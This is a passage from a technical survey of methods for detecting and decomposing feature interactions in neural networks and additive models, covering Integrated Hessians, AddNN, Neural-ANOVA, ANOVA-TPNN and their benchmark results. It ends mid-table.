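A second version tests whether a feature interacts with any other feature, so an analyst can first find the features that interact and then look for the ones they interact with. A third version tests for a three-way interaction by subtracting the effects of all the pairs and single features.

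H² can be high even when an interaction matters little to the model. For example, a model might compute x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Here x₁ and x₂ have no main effects, so H² = 1 for the pair, but their interaction accounts for only about 1% of the model's variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing the interaction's variance by the whole model's variance when the goal is to find only influential interactions.

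The statistic is also slow to compute. Each partial dependence value is an average over the whole dataset, and the formula needs one at every data point, so 1,000 points require about a million runs of the model for each pair. In tests by Tsang and colleagues, the statistic had an average AUC of 0.76. It was applied to Friedman and Popescu's own model, which is built from decision rules, so the score reflects how well that model fitted the data as well as how good the statistic is.

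### Second derivatives and the ReLU problem

In a smooth function, two features interact if their mixed derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is non-zero at some point. Calculating the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, only at the input being explained can miss interactions, even in a smooth network. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of a network that has learned XOR, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is 1. The network's output is almost flat near each of the four possible inputs, so its second derivatives there are close to zero.

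Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice, as described in the previous section. It takes a network, an input x and a baseline x′, and returns a score for every pair of features:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

Integrated Hessians takes a weighted average of the mixed derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. In the XOR network with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the same scores at (1, 1) as at (0, 0), because the network's output is the same at both points. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative score at (1, 1), which shows that the two features cancel each other.

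Networks with ReLU activations pose a harder problem, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Averaging along a line does not help, since the average of zeros is zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve:

SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz))/β

As β increases, the curve gets closer to ReLU, and its second derivative becomes a taller, narrower peak around z = 0. The area under the peak is always 1, so integrating along a line that crosses the crease captures the bend however sharp it is. For the "and" unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the pair's score approaches (log 2)/4, or about 0.17, as β grows.

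The replacement requires no retraining, but choosing β involves a compromise. A large β produces a sharp peak that is easy to miss when sampling points along the line. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points needed that grows with the square of β. A small β makes the calculation easier but makes the network differ more from the original. They cite a proof that SoftPlus hardly changes a network's outputs or its scores for single features, but this does not guarantee the same for interactions. *SmoothHess* (2023) describes the replacement as a common approach. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses a different smooth curve because SoftPlus gave noisier explanations, so the choice of curve can affect the result.

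Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on sums of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. They removed the interactions from the data in the order that each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. The error rose faster with Integrated Hessians' rankings than with Neural Interaction Detection's for all five types of interaction. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians beat every method tested, but a caption excludes an estimate of the Shapley interaction index from that claim. That estimate is much slower, and with 500 features it would have taken about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs.

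Integrated Hessians also works on networks with convolutions or attention, which Neural Interaction Detection cannot handle. But it covers only pairs of features, explains one input at a time, and gives results that depend on the baseline. It also counts part of an interaction as separate effects, which is the leakage described in the previous section.

### Screening interactions before fitting a surrogate

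A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce another model's outputs. An additive surrogate with interaction terms would show a network's interactions directly, but there are too many possible terms to fit. Even 50 features give 20,875 terms involving up to three features.

*Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the terms before fitting. It takes any trained model and its training data. For a set of features, it calculates the mixed derivative of the output with respect to all of them and measures how much that derivative varies when only the other features change. If it does not vary, no larger interaction contains the set, and the algorithm can delete all the candidate terms for such interactions at once.

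The function x₁x₂ + x₃ shows how this works.

1. The derivative with respect to x₃ is always 1, so x₃ has no interactions. The algorithm deletes every set that contains x₃ and another feature.
2. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies, so x₁ may interact with something. The same is true of x₂.
3. The mixed derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is always 1, so no interaction of three or more features contains both.

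Only the pair x₁ and x₂ is left. The algorithm then trains a small network for each remaining term so that the sum of these networks reproduces the original model's outputs. In practice, it uses differences between nearby outputs instead of exact derivatives, so it can work on ReLU networks if the steps are wide enough to cross the boundaries between the network's linear pieces.

On the same ten test functions, Meta-ANOVA had an average AUC of 0.922 for pairs. Choi and colleagues compare this with 0.951 for Neural Interaction Detection. That figure comes from a later paper and is higher than the 0.92 Tsang and colleagues reported themselves. Choi and colleagues attribute Meta-ANOVA's lower score to the method working with any model and being unable to use a network's weights.

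The surrogates lost little accuracy on five real datasets. For Californian house prices, the mean squared error rose from 0.164 for the original model to 0.165 for the surrogate. On German credit data, the AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.778. But only two of the five original models were neural networks, and these scores measure how well each model predicts outcomes. Two equally accurate models can make different predictions, so the scores are weak evidence that a surrogate has the same interactions as the original.

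On the letter dataset, which allows a comparison with Neural Interaction Detection, a surrogate with at most four features in any term had an AUC of 0.994, against 0.996 for the random forest it approximated. So the task can be solved almost perfectly without a 16-way interaction. The network may still have learned one, but linked lower-order interactions are a plausible alternative.

Screening can miss interactions when its thresholds are too high. If one feature gets a low score, screening removes every interaction containing that feature and cannot recover them later. A set that survives may also have no interaction, because a pair's score concerns only the larger sets that contain the pair.

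### A table for every pair

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network with the kind of table that Fisher used for potato yields. The method takes a sample of inputs and a network that predicts a number. It divides each feature's range into a few bins, then uses least squares to fit the network's outputs with a constant, a main effect for each bin and an interaction table for each pair of features. Finally, it shifts the tables so that every row and column of an interaction averages to zero. The result is a heat map for each pair, and the typical size of its entries measures the strength of the interaction.

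Kim and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the network's own functional ANOVA interactions. They scored the rankings with NDCG@5, which is 1 when the five strongest pairs are in the right order.

| Dataset | ORACLE | Best of five Shapley-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, five two-valued features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise from aircraft wing sections | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| kin8nm, a benchmark with about 8,000 data points | 0.99 | 0.94 |

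The comparison favours ORACLE because the reference is the quantity it estimates, while Shapley-based methods divide interactions differently. ORACLE's advantage on the wing data is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval was 0.69 to 1.00 and that of the best alternative was 0.59 to 1.00. Averaging the outputs for each pair separately, without the joint fit, scored 0.99 on that dataset, higher than ORACLE.

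The heat maps were less reliable than the rankings. When Kim and colleagues checked whether the cells with the strongest interaction were in the right places, the overlap with the correct cells was only 20% on the wing data and 36% on kin8nm. The number of bins also matters. On the wing data, five bins per feature scored 0.98, but nine scored 0.85 because many cells then contained too few data points. ORACLE also leaves out interactions of three or more features.

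### The form of an interaction

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to show both whether an interaction exists and what form it takes. The method works with any model that predicts a number. It divides the range of one feature of interest, say x₁, into short intervals. For each data point, it moves x₁ from one end of its interval to the other while keeping the other features fixed, and records the slope of the output.

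In the function x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. At a fixed x₁, this slope varies only because x₁ interacts with x₂. SAILS therefore fits an additive model to the slopes in each interval, with a curve for each of the other features. A curve that is not flat indicates that its feature interacts with x₁.

Comparing the curves across intervals shows what form the interaction takes. If the curves are all the same, the interaction is linear in x₁, as in x₁x₂. If they have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of two separate functions, as in x₁²x₄. If the shape changes, the interaction is neither, as in sin(πx₁x₆). The output includes a significance score for each feature, this classification and a plot.

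Heiß and colleagues ran their main tests on known functions of nine features, so errors from training a model could not affect the results. When the features were independent and all interactions were pairwise, SAILS made very few false detections and classified every form of interaction correctly. Detection still worked when features were correlated, but the test for products became unreliable. Higher-order interactions also disrupted that test, because the curves in each interval are computed as if there were none. The significance scores are only a rough guide, since a model's outputs have no random noise and so violate the assumptions of the significance test.

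Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to three kinds of trained model, none of them a neural network. They used boosted trees to model electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and found with SAILS that solar radiation interacted with all the other features, including the hour. Daytime consumption was higher when radiation was low, which they attribute to artificial lighting on overcast days.

### Interactions that are not in the data

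All of these methods describe a model, so even a perfect method would report interactions that the model has learned by mistake. Friedman and Popescu explain how this happens when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the outcome depends on x₁² and x₂ is almost equal to x₁. Then x₁x₂ predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁² does, so the model could easily learn either one.

They propose a test that estimates how large the H-statistic would be if there were no interactions:

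1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Create artificial outcomes by shuffling that model's errors and adding them to its predictions.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data and calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the original value with the results.

The artificial data contains no real interactions, so any found there are false, and a real one should stand out from them. This test takes a lot of computation for a neural network, because each repetition requires training a new network. The cutoff in Neural Interaction Detection takes less computation but is only a partial check. Its additive model has a network for x₁ that can learn x₁², so adding x₁x₂ should not reduce the error much.

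Comparing several models can also expose doubtful interactions. In one of Heiß and colleagues' simulations, the trained models explained between 80% and 82% of the variance in new data but had learned different interactions. One, a support vector machine, seemed to have interactions with every feature, including three that had no effect on the outcome. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between pairs of neural networks of different sizes. When they compared the ranking from one network with the true interactions of the other, the scores were between 0.96 and 1.00. Such agreement doesn't prove that an interaction is real, because networks trained on the same correlated features can learn the same false interaction.

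## How does an additive network expose its interactions after training?

An additive network is a sum of subnetworks that each take only a few features as input. Two features that are never inputs to the same subnetwork cannot interact, so functional ANOVA takes far less work than in a dense network. Zhou and colleagues called their version AddNN. Three later methods have the same aim but work differently.

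### A sum of small networks

AddNN's output is

f(x) = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₖ(x)

where each g is a small neural network. At the start of training, every subnetwork reads every feature. A penalty known as the group lasso then pushes each one to use only a few. For a single subnetwork, the penalty is

λ × Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

Here wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i into the subnetwork's first layer, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, weights of 0.3 and −0.4 give ‖wᵢ‖ = 0.5.

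The penalty treats all the weights of one feature as a group. It pulls the group towards zero with the same strength however small the weights become, so the weights of a feature that contributes little to the fit all become zero together. A penalty on the squared weights would pull less strongly near zero and leave many small weights in place.

The user has to choose the number of subnetworks and λ, but not the groups of features. Zhou and colleagues used ten subnetworks with two hidden layers each, and set λ between 0.001 and 1 depending on the function.

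### From subnetworks to interaction strengths

Two features in the same subnetwork do not necessarily interact, because the subnetwork may have learned a sum of their separate effects, or another subnetwork may cancel their joint effect. AddNN therefore calculates the ANOVA terms, estimating expectations with averages over n data points. To average over a feature, it substitutes each of the n observed values in turn, regardless of the other features' values. The strength of an interaction is the root mean square of its term over the data.

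Suppose two subnetworks have learned x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, and the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each product splits in the way described earlier, and the results add up:

- the interactions are (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) and (x₂ − ½)(x₃ − ½)
- the main effect of x₂ is x₂ − ½, half of it from each subnetwork
- the main effects of x₁ and x₃ are (x₁ − ½)/2 and (x₃ − ½)/2

We don't need to check whether x₁ and x₃ interact, because neither subnetwork takes both as input. In general, a set of features can interact only if a single subnetwork takes all of them as input.

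### Error bars on interactions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. The distribution starts from a prior and changes in response to the data. For AddNN's first layer, the prior is proportional to exp(−Σ‖wᵢ‖), whose negative logarithm is the group-lasso penalty. To put error bars on an interaction, one draws many sets of weights from the trained distribution, calculates the interaction's ANOVA term for each set and measures how much the results vary.

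Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of approximating the distribution, with data from the function

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

All four found the interaction between x₁ and x₂. With dropout, which randomly switches units off, its strength was 1.51 ± 0.05. The main effects of x₄ and x₅ had strengths of 3.18 and 1.63, close to the 2-to-1 ratio in the formula.

The error bars look too narrow, however. Across the four approximations, the strength of the interaction ranged from 1.40 ± 0.02 to 1.59 ± 0.04, a difference several times larger than the stated uncertainties. The error bars also omit uncertainty about which features each subnetwork should take as input, because AddNN gives each first-layer weight a single value to keep the later layers stable.

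### The complexity theorem

Zhou and colleagues prove that additive structure can make the decomposition practical to compute. Suppose the true function of p features is a sum of k functions, each of which depends on at most c features, where k grows no faster than a power of p and c grows no faster than log p. Then some AddNN predicts the outcome well and has at most k × 2ᶜ possible terms. This number also grows no faster than a power of p, whereas a dense network has 2ᵖ possible terms.

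The calculation for each subnetwork starts with a table of its outputs for every combination of the n sampled values of its features, which takes at most nᶜ evaluations. Averages and subtractions on this table then give all of its ANOVA terms. In a dense network, the table has to cover every combination of all p features. The difference is enormous for ten features in five groups of two, with n = 100:

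| | Additive network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Possible interactions | 5 | 1,013 |
| Evaluations for exact averages | 5 × 100² = 50,000 | 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ |

At a billion evaluations per second, the dense network would take more than 3,000 years.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, so the reduction in the table isn't guaranteed. If training leaves one subnetwork with all ten features, the computation required goes back up to 10²⁰. The group lasso makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The theorem also assumes that the true function is a sum of functions of small groups of features, and we don't know whether this holds for real data.

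The cost is a power of p only if the number of samples is fixed. When the group size is log₂ p, the number of evaluations per subnetwork is

nᶜ = n^(log₂ p) = p^(log₂ n)

so the exponent grows with the logarithm of n. It is about 6.6 for 100 samples and 12.3 for 5,000. With 1,024 features in groups of ten, each subnetwork would need 100¹⁰ evaluations, as many as the dense network in the table. Additive structure therefore saves work only when the groups are really small, perhaps two or three features.

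The comparison also overstates the difficulty for dense networks, because random samples can estimate the averages without evaluating every combination. A pairwise interaction at one point depends on only four averages. Sampling 10,000 random inputs for each takes 40,000 evaluations in total. The standard error of each average is 1% of the standard deviation of the outputs sampled for it, however many features the network has.

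Another way to reduce the computation is to replace each average with the value at a single reference input. Zhou and colleagues note that the number of evaluations then no longer depends on n for either kind of network. Computing all the terms of the ten-feature dense network at one input would take 1,024 evaluations. Zhou and colleagues prefer averages because these allow comparison with the population. For an investor, an average baseline shows how much more an investment of x₁ dollars earns than people earn on average, while a single baseline shows how much more the investor would earn by moving from x₀ to x₁ dollars with everything else unchanged.

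Their estimate of the computation needed for each evaluation also favours AddNN, because it multiplies the computation of successive layers when it should add them. For ten subnetworks with three layers, their formula implies that an equally wide dense network needs 10,000 times as much computation per run as AddNN. Counting the weights between hidden layers gives a factor of about ten.

An additive network's main advantages are that it has fewer candidate interactions and that its terms can be computed exactly. Sampling can estimate a chosen term of a dense network, but it doesn't show which of the 1,013 interactions to examine. It also becomes less reliable for higher-order terms, because a term with m features combines 2ᵐ averages, each with its own error. In an additive network with small groups, any interaction whose features are not all in one group is exactly zero, and the only sampling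 error in the other terms comes from the n data points themselves.

### How well AddNN found interactions

Zhou and colleagues tested AddNN in 2018 on four synthetic functions of ten features, with 5,000 samples per function. They compared it with Neural Interaction Detection, which detects interactions from a trained network's weights. The first function was the one given above. The others also had terms that each involved at most three features, such as 10 exp(x₁x₂) and 6x₈x₉x₁₀.

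The measure was top-rank recall, the fraction of true interactions that a method ranks ahead of its first false one. The table gives the number of interactions found this way at three levels of noise in the outcome.

| Function | True interactions | AddNN, noise variance 1 / 3 / 5 | Neural Interaction Detection, noise variance 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Second | 3 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
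| Third | 4 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 / 10 / 7 | 10 / 7 / 3 |

AddNN did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and worse in one, on the third function at the lowest noise level. At that noise level, the two methods each found ten interactions, so AddNN's advantage appeared only as the noise increased. A plausible reason is that the penalty and the small subnetworks limit how closely AddNN can fit noise.

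The test functions suited AddNN well because each was a sum of terms over small, non-overlapping groups of features. The tests therefore did not include linked interactions such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which Neural Interaction Detection is known to handle poorly. AddNN might also put all three features in one subnetwork, but the ANOVA step could then show that the three-way term was small. Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error for recall, and because each function has at most four interactions, one mistake changes the score a lot.

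The table compares the prediction errors of AddNN, a dense network trained with dropout, and a deep Gaussian process on eight benchmark datasets. A deep Gaussian process is a flexible probabilistic model with no additive structure.

| Dataset | AddNN | Dropout network | Deep Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 3.03 | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| Concrete strength | 5.18 | 5.23 | 5.65 |
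| Energy | 0.65 | 1.66 | 0.47 |
| Kin8nm | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power | 4.04 | 4.02 | 3.68 |
| Protein | 4.07 | 4.36 | 3.72 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the comparison with dropout that AddNN provides its benefits without reducing performance. The deep Gaussian process, whose results appear only in their supplement, had a lower error than AddNN on seven of the eight datasets. Some of these differences, such as the one for Boston, are within the margin of error, but those for energy, power and protein are not. The two models differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of additive structure alone.

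### Averages without sampling

AddNN reduces the computation needed for averages by limiting the number of features in each subnetwork. In *Neural-ANOVA*, Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024) instead train a network so that they can calculate averages directly, even when all the features can interact.

An average over a range is an integral, and integrating is easy for anyone who knows a function whose derivative is the one to integrate. Neural-ANOVA trains a network N so that its mixed derivative with respect to all the features matches the data. For two features,

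f(x₁, x₂) = ∂²N/∂x₁∂x₂

The derivative makes the predictions, and N itself supplies the integrals. If x₁ runs from l₁ to u₁ and x₂ from l₂ to u₂, the integral of f is

N(u₁, u₂) − N(l₁, u₂) − N(u₁, l₂) + N(l₁, l₂)

This is the four-corner difference of N.

For example, for the product x₁x₂, with both features between 0 and 1, a suitable N is x₁²x₂²/4, since its mixed derivative is x₁x₂.

1. For the constant, evaluate N at the four corners. Only N(1, 1) is not zero, so the constant is 1/4.
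2. For the main effect of x₁, differentiate N with respect to x₁ only, which gives x₁x₂²/2. Its value at x₂ = 1 minus its value at x₂ = 0 is x₁/2. Subtracting the constant gives x₁/2 − 1/4.
3. The main effect of x₂ is x₂/2 − 1/4 by the same steps. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from x₁x₂ leaves the interaction, (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

With five features, the integral over all of them takes 2⁵ = 32 evaluations. Limmer and colleagues compare this with at least 10,000 for a common sampling method.

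They tried the method on the Ishigami function, a standard test with the formula sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1x₃⁴ sin(x₁).

| Term | True share of variance | Neural-ANOVA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| Main effect of x₂ | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₃ | 24.4% | 25.6% |

All the other terms have a true share of zero, and the estimates for the remaining main effect and pairs were below one millionth of a percent. Although x₃ has no main effect, interactions involving it account for nearly a quarter of the variance. The small errors in the table come from differences between the fitted model and the true function, and possibly from sampling in the final step, which estimates the variance of each term. The integration formula adds no error because it is exact for the fitted model.

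Exact integrals make training slower. On a test function with seven features, training took 858 seconds, against 121 for an ordinary network. Repeated differentiation is practical only up to about ten features. ReLU networks are unsuitable, as they are for other methods based on mixed derivatives, so Limmer and colleagues used smoother activations. Their results exclude a few training runs that diverged on two of the real datasets.

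Accuracy on real data was mixed. The table gives the prediction error of an ordinary network, of Neural-ANOVA with all its terms and with only its main effects, and of a neural additive model, which has no interactions.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Neural-ANOVA, all terms | Neural-ANOVA, main effects only | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston (test function) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
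| Noise from aircraft wing sections | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| Power plant output | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Concrete strength | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.151 | 0.071 |

Neural-ANOVA had twice the error of an ordinary network on the wing data. On the concrete strength data, which were scarce, even the model without interactions did better.

The last two columns should match if the features are independent and uniform, because the main effects in functional ANOVA are then the best additive approximation. They do match for the piston function, but not for the wing and concrete data. A likely reason is that Neural-ANOVA computes exact integrals but over a uniform distribution, which includes combinations of features that rarely or never occur in the real data.

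### Components that are unique by construction

A model with interactions can divide the same function among its components in many ways, unless each component has to average to zero. Purification removes this ambiguity after training. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) prevent it with a model called ANOVA-TPNN, which builds every component from pieces that already average to zero.

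Each piece is a smooth step. Let s(x) be an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with a position and width that the model learns. The piece is

φ(x) = 1 − s(x) + c × s(x)

which moves from 1 to c as x increases. If s̄ is the average of s(x) over the data, the model sets c = −(1 − s̄)/s̄. The average of φ is then (1 − s̄) + c × s̄ = 0. For example, a sharp step with a quarter of the data above it has c = −3, and ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = 0.

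A main effect is a weighted sum of such steps. An interaction is a weighted sum of products, each with one step per feature. If each step averages to zero over its feature, the product averages to zero over any of its features. For example, the product of two sharp steps at the medians of x₁ and x₂ is +1 when both features are on the same side of their medians and −1 otherwise, which is the same shape as the centred XOR.

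The zero averages hold throughout training, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the model. Park and colleagues prove that enough steps can approximate any component that has zero averages and no infinitely steep slopes. Halving their bound on the error takes about twice as many steps for a main effect, four times as many for a pair of features and eight times for three.

The stability score compares ten versions of each component, which come from training the model on ten random samples of the same dataset. At each input, it divides the squared differences from the average version by the sum of the squared values, so identical versions score zero. The other models were a neural additive model and a neural basis model, which builds all its components from a shared set of learned curves. The table gives scores for models with pairwise interactions.

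| Dataset | ANOVA-TPNN | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| Wine quality | 0.049 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| Letter recognition | 0.026 | 0.075 | 0.081 |

ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable in 17 of 18 comparisons on nine datasets, each modeled with and without pairwise interactions. The exception was the letter dataset without interactions.

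Unique components explain only part of this advantage. ANOVA-TPNN was usually more stable even in models without interactions, where only constants can shift between components. Its simple steps may also be less sensitive to changes in the data. There is more direct evidence that the constraint matters in models with pairs, where Park and colleagues found that ANOVA-TPNN's components became highly unstable without it.

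The models differed even more in how well they identified which components were real. Park and colleagues ranked main effects and pairs by size on three synthetic functions. ANOVA-TPNN's AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, while the neural basis model scored 0.48 to 0.52, about the same as guessing, and the neural additive model scored only 0.31 to 0.38. On the first function, the three models had almost the same prediction error (3.48, 3.51 and 3.47), so the misleading components could not be detected from accuracy. Much of the gap may come from main effects that ended up in the networks for pairs, and purification might remove it without a new kind of network.

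A unique decomposition does not guarantee that the model has learned the right function. In one experiment, ANOVA-TPNN predicted whether photographs of celebrities showed men or women, using attributes that another network had recognised. In the trained model, having no beard and wearing lipstick each raised the predicted probability that the person was a man. When Park and colleagues forced these and several other effects into the expected direction, accuracy changed only from 98.5% to 98.4%, so two models with opposite explanations were almost equally accurate.

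Known components also make Shapley values easy to compute, since each term is simply divided equally among its features. Park and colleagues fitted an ANOVA-TPNN without interactions to the outputs of a tree-based model of wine quality, and compared its Shapley values with those from a standard approximation. They report that the signs were identical for three wines, but in the figures they print, 30 of the 33 signs agree.

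The main limitation is that someone has to choose the components in advance. With 50 features, adding every three-way interaction would require 19,600 more components. Park and colleagues could not include even all the pairs for datasets with 136 to 699 features, so they used Neural Interaction Detection to choose 300 or 500 pairs. The model could not include any interaction that this step missed.

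### Searching for higher-order interactions

*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian-TPNN, a model that learns its components from the data. It uses the same products of steps, but treats the number of products and the features in each one as unknown. Gradient descent can't learn these because adding a feature is a discrete change.

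The method instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that proposes a change to the model and accepts or rejects it according to the fit and the prior. The prior favours a small number of products and few features in each. The possible changes are:

- Add a product with randomly chosen features.
- Copy the feature set of an existing product, add one more feature, and include the result as a new product.
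- Delete a product.
- Add, remove or replace a feature in an existing product.

The second change lets the search reach higher-order interactions one step at a time. From the product of x₁ and x₂, it can propose the product of x₁, x₂ and x₅ while keeping the original product. The model never has to hold all possible interactions in memory.

A random choice of features works poorly when there are many of them. Bayesian-TPNN therefore favours features that were important in a model trained beforehand, either a dense network or a set of decision trees. The search then depends on that first model, and it will seldom try a useful feature that had little importance there. Step-by-step growth should also have difficulty with an interaction whose features have no joint effects in smaller groups, because the intermediate steps would not improve the fit.

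Park and colleagues tested the search on three synthetic functions with 50 features. The table gives the AUC for ranking real components above false ones, with ANOVA-TPNN's score in brackets.

| Order of the component | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.83 (0.86) | 1.00 (0.78) |
| 2 | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.92 (0.70) |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

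Bayesian-TPNN could search for three-way interactions, which ANOVA-TPNN could not include. It found them reliably for only one of the three functions.

On most of the eight real datasets, Bayesian-TPNN was about as accurate as ANOVA-TPNN, which suggests that interactions among three or more features added little. The clearest exception was Madelon, a classification dataset with 500 features, where Bayesian-TPNN had an AUC of 0.854, against 0.587 for ANOVA-TPNN and 0.884 for boosted decision trees. The strongest component of Bayesian-TPNN on Madelon was an interaction among four features. On Servo, a small regression dataset, Bayesian-TPNN reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.351, and its second-strongest component also involved four features.

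The search produces many versions of the model, so each component has a range of plausible shapes. Unlike AddNN's error bars, this range includes uncertainty about which features belong together. Park and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the probability distribution over models concentrates around the true components. The proof assumes that every region of feature values has some chance of occurring. It applies to the exact distribution, which a search of limited length may not reach.

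## What does additive structure cost, and what else does it buy?

An additive model cannot represent the interactions it leaves out, so it loses accuracy wherever they matter. In recent comparisons, this loss was large on some datasets and negligible on others, and adding pairwise interactions usually recovered much of it. On small datasets, leaving interactions out often improved predictions. Additive structure also makes it easier to notice when a model has learned something dangerous, and to prove which features determine a prediction.

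### From single curves to larger groups

In 1986, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models, which add up one shape function for each feature. For a classifier, the sum is usually the log-odds. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed neural additive models, in which a separate small network learns each shape function and all the networks are trained together. Unlike AddNN's subnetworks, each of these networks takes only one feature, so the model contains no interactions.

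Models of the type GA2M add a limited number of pairs. The best-known is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which uses small decision trees instead of networks. Hu and colleagues describe how it learns:

1. Fit the main effects. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, each time adding a small tree that uses one feature and corrects part of the remaining error.
2. Rank the pairs. A quick test called FAST cuts the range of both features in two, fits a constant in each of the four resulting quadrants and measures how much the error falls.
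3. Keep the best pairs, and fit trees that use only those two features to the remaining error.

GAMI-Net follows a similar plan with neural networks, then retrains all of them together. It considers a pair of features only if at least one of them has a main effect worth keeping. This rule saves time, but it would miss the product of two centred, independent features, which has no main effects.

*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) allows interactions among more than two features. Enouen and Liu train a dense network and use a detection method called Archipelago to score its interactions. Their algorithm starts with single features and considers a larger set only if more than half of the smaller sets inside it scored above a threshold. They then train a new network, called SIAN, with one subnetwork for each selected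 set.

### How much accuracy do additive models lose?

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compares additive models with a dense network and with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. The first two rows of the table give prediction errors (lower is better), and the others give AUC (higher is better).

| Dataset | Dense network | XGBoost | Neural additive model | Neural additive model with pairs | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs |
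|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.501 | 0.443 | 0.572 | 0.492 | 0.559 | 0.492 |
| Release year of songs | 78.5 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.835 | 0.848 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| Income | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Credit | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.982 |

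On the four classification datasets, the neural additive model came within 0.004 of the dense network without interactions. On house prices, its error was 14% higher than the dense network's. Adding pairwise interactions brought the error slightly below the dense network's, but it was still 11% above XGBoost's.

Xiong and colleagues also propose a model, which had an error of 0.451 on house prices, close to XGBoost's. It trains several small networks for each feature and combines their outputs with weights that depend on all the features. They class it with the models that can be explained one feature at a time. But because of those weights, a feature's contribution can fall anywhere within a band instead of following a single curve, and the width of the band comes from interactions.

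The ranking of methods also depends on the datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on regression datasets from the PMLB benchmark collection.

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) reports a less favourable result for EBM. Its model, MJBoost, adds up the outputs of many units. Each unit sums one curve per feature and passes the total through another curve, which lets it represent interactions of any order. On 35 regression tasks, MJBoost had a lower error than EBM on 21 and a higher error on 2, and its error was 29% lower on average.

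Stopping at pairs may explain part of that gap, even though main effects and pairs accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variance of the fitted MJBoost models. If the data contain little noise, the small missing share of the variance can make up much of the remaining error. But some of the gap probably has nothing to do with higher-order interactions, because EBM also differs from MJBoost in other ways. It builds its curves from steps, and it ran with default settings while MJBoost was tuned by cross-validation. On 32 two-class classification tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

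Enouen and Liu's results show how accuracy changes with the largest interaction allowed. The table gives mean squared errors, except for the Higgs particle physics data, where it gives the AUC.

| Dataset | SIAN, no interactions | SIAN, up to 2 features | SIAN, up to 3 | SIAN, up to 5 | Dense network | XGBoost |
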